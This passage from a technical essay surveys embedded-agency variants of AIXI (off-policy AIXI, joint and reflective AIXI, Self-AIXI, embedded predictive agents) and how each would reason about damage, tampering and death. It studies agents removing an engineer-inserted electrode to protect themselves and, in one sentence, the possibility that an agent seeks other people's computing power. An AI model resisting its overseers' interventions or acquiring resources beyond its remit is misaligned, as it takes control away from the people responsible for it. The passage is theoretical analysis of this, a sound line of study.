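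The simplest way to fill the gap is to apply AIXI's formula to the recorded actions and percepts, whatever they are. Wyeth compares this version to someone who watches a dumb friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The friend's clumsy moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. If an electrode makes the agent act badly, the agent treats those actions like the friend's moves and assumes that it will choose its next action itself.

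The alternative ignores the recorded actions. If AIXI always breaks ties in the same way, its policy is deterministic, so the percepts alone determine what it would have chosen at every step:

$$a^*_t := \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}).$$

Wyeth calls this agent off-policy AIXI. At each step, it acts on a history that combines the recomputed choices $a^*$ with the percepts it remembers. Recomputing the past multiplies the time an approximation needs by about $t$, so the thousandth step takes roughly a thousand times as long as it would without recomputation.

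Orseau and Ring used the same recalculation to detect false memories. Wyeth instead assumes that the remembered percepts are true and that something may have changed the actions. An agent exposed to both kinds of interference could not tell from a mismatch alone which had occurred.

Wyeth thinks people may be more like the second agent. They mostly remember their actions as what they saw and felt their bodies do, which is part of their percepts. They may reconstruct the choice behind each movement afterwards. He calls this argument far from rigorous.

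### The electrode

Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons. The right button pays 1 and the left pays 0. Engineers insert an electrode that flips the robot's choice with probability 0.8. The robot chooses right ten times, and the electrode turns eight of those choices into left. The two versions of AIXI reason about these ten steps as follows:

| | Simple extension | Off-policy AIXI |
|---|---|---|
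| Actions in its history | Left eight times, right twice | Right ten times |
| Rewards | 0 for every left, 1 for every right | 0 eight times, 1 twice |
| Value of choosing right | 1 | 0.2 |

In the first agent's history, right has always given a reward of 1 and left a reward of 0, so nothing looks wrong. The agent keeps choosing right and expects a reward of 1 each time, but it receives 0.2 on average. The second agent learns that choosing right gives an average reward of only 0.2. If it tries left, it will find that this gives 0.8, because the electrode usually turns left into right.

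The difference also affects whether the robot protects itself. Suppose it can keep the electrode out by giving up 0.1 reward per step, and it remembers that the action "right" always gave a reward of 1 before the operation. The first agent compares a reward of 0.9 without the electrode to an imagined 1 with it, so it leaves the electrode in and loses 0.7 per step. The second agent compares 0.9 without the electrode to 0.8 with it, so it removes the electrode.

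### Tampering as part of the environment

An anonymous AIXI specialist had already made a similar argument in reply to the early posts about the anvil. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, choosing one action has the effect of another, so AIXI believes it chose to stretch out its left arm but sees the right one move. This is a different environment, and AIXI's hypotheses already include it if a computer can calculate how the actions change. The specialist added that nobody could fully understand interference that no computer can calculate, and that this limit applies to computable agents too.

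Wyeth turns this idea into a theorem. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $f(a'_i \mid a_i, h_i)$ be the probability that the tampering replaces the choice $a_i$ with the executed action $a'_i$, given everything executed and perceived before step $i$. He then defines an extended environment $\mu_f$ that contains the tampering:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i, h_i).$$

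In the example, $\mu$ has a right button that always pays 1. In $\mu_f$, pressing right pays 1 with probability 0.2, and nobody interferes with the agent. Wyeth proves that off-policy AIXI, with its actions corrupted by $f$, receives any sequence of percepts in $\mu$ with the same probability as an intact AIXI in $\mu_f$:

$$P(e_{1:t} \mid \mu,\; f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}) = P(e_{1:t} \mid \mu_f,\; \pi_{\text{AIXI}}).$$

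The left side is a sum over every sequence of executed actions that could have led to the percepts. Each term is the probability that $\mu$ produces those percepts in response to those actions, multiplied by the probability that the tampering turned the agent's choices into those actions. Off-policy AIXI's choices depend only on the percepts, so they are the same $a^*$ in every term. The sum is therefore the definition of $\mu_f$ with $a^*$ as the input, and $a^*$ is what AIXI would choose in $\mu_f$. The proof does not work for the simple extension because that agent's choices depend on the executed actions and can differ from term to term.

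Since rewards are part of the percepts, the two agents also collect the same expected reward. Wyeth interprets this to mean that off-policy AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption. The theorem shows only that it does as well as AIXI would in a world with unreliable buttons, and AIXI can do badly in a world it has not yet learned about. If the first tampering is fatal, $\mu_f$ contains a trap, and neither agent is guaranteed to avoid it.

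The theorem holds even if the agent can't see what its body does, but such an agent can't tell whether the electrode has changed its action or the right button now gives less reward. Wyeth therefore adds a corollary for an agent whose percepts show every executed action, as a perfect mirror would. These percepts are consistent with only one sequence of executed actions, so the agent can compare the button it chose with the button its hand pressed and learn when they differ.

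### From the electrode to the anvil

The rest of Wyeth's argument is informal. Engineers first give the agent data about the outside world and tamper with its processor without doing lasting harm. The tampering follows the laws of physics, so the agent's shortest explanation of it is a program that applies the same laws to the world and to the machine that controls its body. That program should also predict that a falling anvil would permanently corrupt the agent's actions and perhaps leave it with a reward of 0 forever. The agent therefore avoids the anvil when the engineers later give it powerful limbs.

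Invented numbers can show how the evidence might build up. Suppose the engineers disturb the processor with a magnet, then heat, then an electrode. One hypothesis lists each kind of interference separately, which takes 20 bits each. Another derives them all from physics the agent already knows, and takes 60 bits to specify where the processor is and how it moves the arm. The two hypotheses have equal weight after three kinds of interference. After a fourth, the physical hypothesis has about a million times the weight of the other.

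This supports Cyan's side of the argument with Bensinger about program length. The physical hypothesis predicts that a crushed processor sends no signals to the arm, so a program in which the agent regains control after the blow would need an exception. Even if the exception added no length, the two programs would have equal weight, and the agent would give permanent loss of control a probability of 1/2, far more than the about 7% needed to keep it on the clifftop.

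The agent still doesn't believe that its choices depend on its processor, so it expects to go on choosing after the anvil falls. This mistake is harmless if the program the agent relies on ignores every action after the damage, because all later choices then have the same value. AIXI's formula could always use such a program. Off-policy AIXI can also gather evidence for it, but the simple extension can't because it never records that anything overrode its choice.

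Wyeth's conclusion depends on several assumptions. Engineers still have to protect the agent early on, perhaps with the help of pain sensors. The agent must be able to see its own actions. Its memory of past percepts must also survive the tampering, so it cannot learn any lesson that the tampering would make it forget.

Wyeth also assumes that somebody has physically built a very good approximation of AIXI. He relies on his "AIXI = God Thesis", the claim that any theory that people can easily describe, and that doesn't refer to AIXI itself, has a reasonable prior weight, so AIXI will eventually adopt it if it is useful for prediction. Wyeth needs this thesis to get from mild tampering to the anvil because nobody has calculated the length of the relevant programs. He expects that solving the other problems of embedded agents would take a few more tricks.

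### Existential despair

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns that an agent which learns this much physics may conclude that its choices do nothing. He imagines an approximate AIXI inside an indestructible box. One wire brings in its percepts, and another carries out its actions. The agent can infer the laws of physics and the world's initial state, and it considers two models:

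- In Model 1, the agent's choices appear on the outgoing wire, and physics determines everything else.
- In Model 2, physics determines everything, including the signals from the computer in the box, and the agent's choices have no effect.

Both models predict every percept correctly. Model 1 also has to specify the outgoing wire and the times at which the agent sets its voltage. Christiano estimates that this makes it around 10,000 bits longer, which would give Model 2 about $10^{3010}$ times the weight of Model 1.

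Model 2 has no direct influence on what the agent does, because every action is equally good in it. If these were the only two models, the agent would act on Model 1 and be as careless about its hardware as any other Cartesian agent. But many other models are longer than Model 2 and shorter than Model 1. Christiano's deliberately silly example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs one particular string of 19 binary digits. Specifying that string takes far fewer bits than specifying the outgoing wire, so Model 3 outweighs Model 1. The agent outputs the string, doesn't get the reward, and moves on to a similar model with a different string. There are 524,288 strings of that length. Christiano expects the real behaviour to be equally arbitrary, though less orderly.

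An approximate agent might escape this problem because it cannot fully simulate its own computer. It can check Model 1 against nearly every signal on the outgoing wire, but has time to check Model 2 against only a few. If it gives each unchecked bit an even chance of being right, 10,000 unchecked bits cancel Model 2's advantage. Christiano thinks good behaviour is fragile if it depends on an AI failing to realise something. On this view, Xia's scanner would do harm, because an agent that can observe its hardware may see the circuits that set the outgoing signal, and Model 1 then explains little that Model 2 does not.

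Wyeth first replies that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, which doesn't add to their length, and can copy them onto the outgoing wire. A commenter under *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes an agent connected to a station that repeats its outputs back to it. A program that copies the agent's outputs is short however complicated they are, while a program that ignores them has to generate the same complicated sequence by itself.

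This does not fully answer Christiano. His 10,000 bits specify where the choices enter the physical world, and they are still needed with the free input. Model 2 avoids them by computing the agent's actions from physics, so the outcome depends on how well a program can do that. Wyeth expects this to be very difficult, especially since AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class. Suppose the best physical program gives each correct action a probability of 90%, while the recomputed choice is certain to match. The physical program then loses about 0.15 bits per step, so its 10,000-bit advantage is gone after about 66,000 steps.

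When an electrode is active, the recomputed choices stop matching what the body does, and a program that includes the physics of the electrode predicts better. Wyeth concludes that off-policy AIXI believes it has free will exactly when it does. He sees this as partly agreeing with Christiano, since the agent does discover that the outside world can interfere with its actions. The agent then has a reason to prevent the interference, and it remains confident in its choices the rest of the time.

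Christiano answered the claim that an agent can't model itself by noting that he can't simulate himself either, but still believes that his behaviour follows from physical law. This answer seems weak for AIXI, because its formula gives weight only to programs that actually output the right percepts. It is stronger for an approximation that reasons as people do. Such an agent might accept that physics determines its actions long before it could predict any of them, and the despair argument would then apply to it.

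Wyeth's other reply is that the strange models would probably cancel out. In a comment on *AIXI and Existential Despair*, one reader pairs each program that rewards a certain string with an equally long one that punishes it, so that together they give no reason to output or avoid the string. Christiano considers it outlandishly unlikely that all such models would balance. He seems right if Model 1 really is 10,000 bits behind, because a one-bit difference between paired programs would leave an imbalance that vastly outweighs Model 1. If Model 1 has caught up by predicting better, the strange models no longer dominate, and an approximate balance would be enough.

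Wyeth and Hutter later studied a version of AIXI that has to explain its actions and percepts by the same rules. That agent does not have the free input that Wyeth's first reply relies on.

### Gains in computing power

Wyeth's theorem assumes that the agent can recompute exactly what AIXI would have chosen. A real machine can only approximate this choice, and the approximation improves as the machine runs for longer or gets faster hardware. If the agent later reconsiders its choice at step 100 with ten times the computing power, it may prefer a different action from the one it took. The mismatch looks just like interference from an electrode, although the agent itself made a poorer choice at the time.

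Wyeth recognizes that such an agent might conclude that more computing power reduces the corruption of its actions, and so try to get more. He has not been able to prove that this happens, because the approximations may change unpredictably on the way to the right answer. If it does happen, the mechanism that protects the agent's hardware would also give the agent a reason to acquire other people's. The agent's own revisions could also hide real tampering. If it changes its mind about 5% of its past actions, it will struggle to notice an electrode that alters one in a thousand.

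A commenter on Wyeth's proposal thought that approximate agents could predict the effects of losing computing power fairly easily, but would find the effects of gaining it much harder to predict. An agent can observe its performance fall when engineers slow its processor, but it cannot work out in advance what a version of itself ten times smarter would do, or what that version would do after improving itself again. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and left open whether off-policy AIXI can pursue such increases.

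Wyeth also leaves open how much the agent can learn without being tampered with. The agent discovers its dependence on hardware only through effects on its own performance, and perhaps could not suspect that it runs on a computer just from seeing that computers exist. Wyeth is not certain of this, and can't think of a case where it would matter in practice. It might matter for an unmodified robot that encounters an anvil for the first time, if nobody has ever put a magnet near its processor.

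## Agents that predict their own actions

Off-policy AIXI recomputes its past choices exactly, so it has no reason to doubt its control over its body until something interferes with it. An agent could instead treat its own actions as data, assigning probabilities to them and learning from them as it does with percepts. It might then learn something about the machine it runs on even from its ordinary behaviour. Theorists have developed this idea in four designs: joint AIXI, reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their theorems concern prediction, reward and games, not death, damage or self-preservation, so we have to infer what each agent would do with an anvil.

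### What an action reveals

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter instead average over hypotheses that predict the whole history, actions included:

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t).$$

Here $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis and $w_i$ is its prior weight. If the agent considers taking action $a$ after history $h$, the weight of each hypothesis becomes

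$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}.$$

When the agent acts, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which that action was likely and less to the others. Choosing an action can therefore change the agent's beliefs even about things that the action cannot affect. An agent that takes this into account follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only the action's effects.

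*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between an AI agent and its exact copy. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives nothing. A Cartesian agent takes the copy's choice as fixed, so it expects to receive 1 more by defecting, whatever the copy does. An evidential agent that assigns probability $q$ to the other player making the same choice as itself expects $2q$ from cooperating and $3-2q$ from defecting. It therefore cooperates if $q$ is above 3/4, which is the case against an exact copy, where $q$ is 1.

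An agent that can predict its own actions has trouble evaluating the ones it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, it can't calculate the expected value of taking the ten, because that requires dividing by the probability of taking it, which is 0. A related agent, which searches for proofs about the results of its actions, can prove that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and it then takes the five. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the claim about the ten is true and thinking for longer doesn't correct the error.

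*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the division by zero with a "grain of uncertainty": the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. Including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. But the estimated value of an unlikely action then depends on the hypotheses that gave that action the highest probability, which could be dangerous if, for example, the agent is at the edge of a cliff.

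Suppose the agent gives 99% of its weight to a world in which the fall is fatal and robots like itself jump once in 10,000 visits. It gives the other 1% to a world with a large reward at the bottom, where such robots jump half the time. A Cartesian agent that values death at 0 and the large reward at 100 values jumping at 1, so it stays on the clifftop, where it expects 60. An evidential agent treats jumping as evidence for the second world, which would raise that world's weight from 1% to about 98%, so it values jumping at about 98 and jumps.

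If designers built robots to jump only where a reward was waiting, a robot that found itself jumping would have good reason to expect a reward. But this robot jumps because it has calculated that jumping would be evidence of a reward, and a robot in the first world could make the same calculation. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown how often a universal prior would produce such a case. Still, an agent that learns about the world from its own actions may stop expecting a dangerous action to harm it merely by considering that action.

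### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Joint AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the joint distribution. Wyeth and Hutter call this the most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent, and report that others usually assumed without proof that it would fail.

One test uses perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. AIXI learns this easily because its hypotheses include a short program that copies its input. That program never makes a mistake, so AIXI's predictions converge on the right answer. Each of Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions, so a hypothesis that models the copying perfectly can still lose weight because it predicted the actions badly.

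Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence to show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to a correct copy keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1. If that level were 0.9, the whole sequence of percepts would have a probability of at most about 0.5% after 50 such drops, and this would keep falling towards zero.

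The proof relies on actions chosen to defeat the predictor. No computer could generate these actions, since joint AIXI would eventually learn to predict any computable sequence. Wyeth and Hutter allow for such sequences because joint AIXI's choices come from a process outside its own hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those choices. They acknowledge that joint AIXI may never act this way, and that nobody knows whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. In the copying environment, an agent that always chose 1 would receive the maximum reward and produce a very predictable sequence.

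Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the probabilities of the next symbol are scaled up to total 1, the agent learns any deterministic environment whose percepts never end. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

Together, the two theorems show that the probability the correct copy lacks in the copying environment must be missing altogether, rather than assigned to a wrong copy, since scaling up the probabilities solves the problem. If missing probability represents death, as Martin and colleagues propose, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to imminent death might never approach zero, even in an environment that cannot hurt it. AIXI's would approach zero there. Scaling up the probabilities would also prevent this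 error in joint AIXI, but the agent could then represent death only as a state with a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter do not draw these conclusions about death.

They mention another mixture that would pass the copying test. It turns each hypothesis into a rule for predicting percepts from actions, then weights the rules only by how well they predicted the percepts. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI would give it, so it also learns to copy.

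### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Joint AIXI might avoid its difficulties if its hypotheses included an agent like itself, but the obstacle is an infinite regress. If two players each try to predict the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way around this problem using a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program will output 1 greater than 30%?", even when that program can consult the same oracle.

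The oracle can handle even a program that does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer with probability 1/2. The program then outputs each digit with probability 1/2, which is the threshold at which the definition allows a random answer. A program can find any other probability by asking repeated questions, each of which halves the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth.

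Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that can consult such an oracle. One of these programs can approximate the best policy for a mixture of them as closely as one likes, so the hypotheses include worlds that contain reflective AIXI. Game theorists say that beliefs contain a "grain of truth" when they give positive probability to what is actually happening, including the other players' strategies. A Bayesian agent with such beliefs learns to predict correctly.

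Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. They show that the strategies can be limit-computable, meaning that a real computer can produce estimates that approach the right answer, although there is no general way to tell how close they are. For any computable game, they find strategies that, with probability approaching 1, come arbitrarily close to being best responses to one another. The players don't need to know the rules at first, or even that other players exist.

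Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because it may be easier to approximate than AIXI itself. They think reflective AIXI's main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own intelligence. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that different players share one oracle, but they consider the assumption sensible for an agent modelling itself.

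The oracle has a side effect that matters for self-preservation. If a program never produces a next symbol, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible symbols, and the definition doesn't determine how. Suppose a program simulates a robot jumping off a cliff and then prints nothing more. AIXI assigns a value of 0 to the missing output. For reflective AIXI, the oracle replaces the missing output with percepts that may include rewards. If these rewards are worth more than the 60 the agent expects on the clifftop, the program gives reflective AIXI a reason to jump, although it would have deterred AIXI. Programs that keep printing percepts with a reward of 0 after the fall would still deter reflective AIXI, but their weight relative to programs that stop printing is again unknown.

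The strategies in the theorem about unknown games may also lead players into traps. Like Kosoy's agent, each player uses Thompson sampling, occasionally drawing one hypothesis at random and following the best policy for it, but it has no advisor to keep it out of traps. The theorem requires only asymptotic optimality, and a robot that has crushed itself meets that standard automatically.

### Self-AIXI

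Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 as an agent that avoids AIXI's enormous search through future actions. It is uncertain about its environment and about its own policy. One mixture, $\xi$, predicts percepts. A second, $\zeta$, averages over policies the agent might be following and gives more weight to those that predicted its past actions well. The agent then chooses

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a} V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}\,a).$$

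The agent compares its possible next actions, assuming that it will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts. It plans only one step ahead but still counts rewards in the distant future. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

Each choice improves slightly on what $\zeta$ predicted. As these improvements accumulate in the history, $\zeta$ learns to predict them, and looking one step ahead begins to work like looking further ahead. But this can fail. Suppose a robot in a corridor can stop at the first of two doors for a reward of 6, or go through both for a reward of 10. AIXI values going through the first door at 10. Self-AIXI may assign equal probability to going through the second door and to turning back for no reward, so it values going through the first door at 5 and stops. If it had often reached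 the second door and gone through, it might put the probability of doing so again at 90% and value going through the first door at 9. But if it always stops at the first door, it never learns how it would behave at the second.

The 2023 proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI excludes such cases by assuming, roughly, that an unusual action does not lead to a situation where the agent's predicted behaviour is much worse than the best plan. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, and Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI. The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers, but gives no example of a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles.

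*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn about its world. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of the 2023 assumptions unjustified and replaces them by making the agent occasionally act at random. The paper proves that this version eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible performance. However, random exploration is dangerous near an anvil. If one of a robot's ten actions drops the anvil, and the robot acts at random on 1% of steps, it randomly drops the anvil on one step in a thousand on average. Even if it never chooses to drop the anvil, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

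### An agent inside the universe it predicts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. It updates the first only on its actions and the second only on its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by a team mostly at Google, removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a universe, a single program that produces the agent's actions and its percepts in turn. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after every action and every percept.

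The mixture over universes contains a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept. The paper defines two main kinds of agent that use this mixture. One finds the best policy for the environment model and ignores the self-model. The other looks one step ahead, like Self-AIXI, and relies on the self-model for everything afterwards. A generalised version looks $k$ steps ahead before relying on the self-model.

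If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions about itself and everything else converge on the truth with probability 1. Finding a class of universes that meets this condition is hard because the true universe contains the agent. The paper gives two solutions, both of which include all computable universes. One extends reflective oracles. The other uses a new device called a reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own mixture instead of about individual programs. It leaves out the probability that belongs to programs that stop producing output, so it doesn't predict percepts that those programs never produce. However, all agents that use it must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

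The paper also proves that the Solomonoff prior always links an agent's policy to its environment. If a world contains several similar agents, a program can describe their common parts once and reuse the description. This makes the program shorter, so the prior gives that world more weight. The agent can then predict others from its knowledge of itself. When several of these agents interact, they approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each responds as well as it can given its beliefs about how its own choices are related to the others'. Copies of an agent can cooperate in such an equilibrium.

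In two footnotes, the paper interprets missing probability as death. The agent has ceased to exist if its policy fails to produce an action, and the world has ended if the environment fails to produce a percept. The first case includes a crushed processor next to a working camera, which AIXI's measure loss leaves out. The paper also counts the rewards an agent collects before it dies, whereas some earlier work counted only the rewards of lives that never end. Under that earlier definition, an agent with a constant 1% risk of death per step would value all its plans at 0 and have no reason to prefer one over another.

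These definitions don't lead to any theorem about self-preservation. An appendix states that the theory does not consider an agent whose policy is modified by itself or by its environment, so the theory does not cover an anvil falling on the agent.

### Who makes the next choice?

The lightning example shows what the four designs might do about damage. Suppose the fruit-picking robot has already waited once. It correctly predicts that lightning will fuse its processor before the third cycle, after which the processor will almost always output "wait". Picking now earns 3, and picking in the third cycle would earn 5. Suppose that an agent with a self-model gives a 1% chance to picking in the third cycle. The following values are inferred from the definitions:

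| Design | How it treats the third action | Value of waiting again |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Assumes the best one | 5 |
| Reflective AIXI | Assumes the best one | 5 |
| Self-AIXI | Predicts it | 0.05 |
| Embedded agent that ignores its self-model | Assumes the best one | 5 |
| Embedded agent that looks one step ahead | Predicts it | 0.05 |
| Embedded agent that looks two steps ahead | Assumes the best one | 5 |

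The agents that assume they will take the best third action wait and lose the fruit. Predicting their own actions doesn't help them, because their formulas still take the maximum over later actions, as AIXI's does. Joint AIXI may even treat its imagined choice as evidence that the damage never happened. Its hypotheses about a fused processor give "pick" a very low probability, so they lose most of their weight once the agent supposes it will pick. Both Reflective AIXI and AIXI could avoid the mistake by using a program that ignores the third action.

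Self-AIXI and the one-step embedded agent pick the fruit now if their self-models are right about the lightning. They would also avoid an anvil if they expected being hit by it to reduce their reward, but they would learn about this danger in different ways.

Watching anvils crush many computers just like its own would not change what Self-AIXI expects to do after an anvil hits its own computer, because its beliefs about its policy change only when it acts. To predict the effect of a blow, it would need a record of its actions changing when something disturbed its processor, so it depends on such tampering about as much as off-policy AIXI does. Without that record, it might predict that it would go on picking fruit after being crushed.

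The embedded agent could learn from what happens to other computers. Suppose it has seen ten robots of its own model stop acting after a blow. A short program might use one description of the controller for all ten and for the agent itself, and would predict that the agent stops after a blow too. A program that made an exception for the agent would be longer and have less weight. An agent that explains its own actions and its twin's with the same program has a reason to apply the twin's fate to itself, which Bensinger argued AIXI lacks. The embedded agent could therefore be wary of the first anvil it encounters, even if nobody has ever put a magnet near its processor.

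This depends on the agent looking only one step ahead. The paper proves that embedded agents approach optimal planning without the condition that Self-AIXI needed, but only if they look further and further ahead over time. Each additional step replaces a prediction about the agent's behaviour with the assumption that it will choose the best action. An agent that looks two steps ahead already waits for the lightning. One that looks 100 steps ahead assumes that it will make 99 more choices after this one, regardless of what it has learned about anvils.
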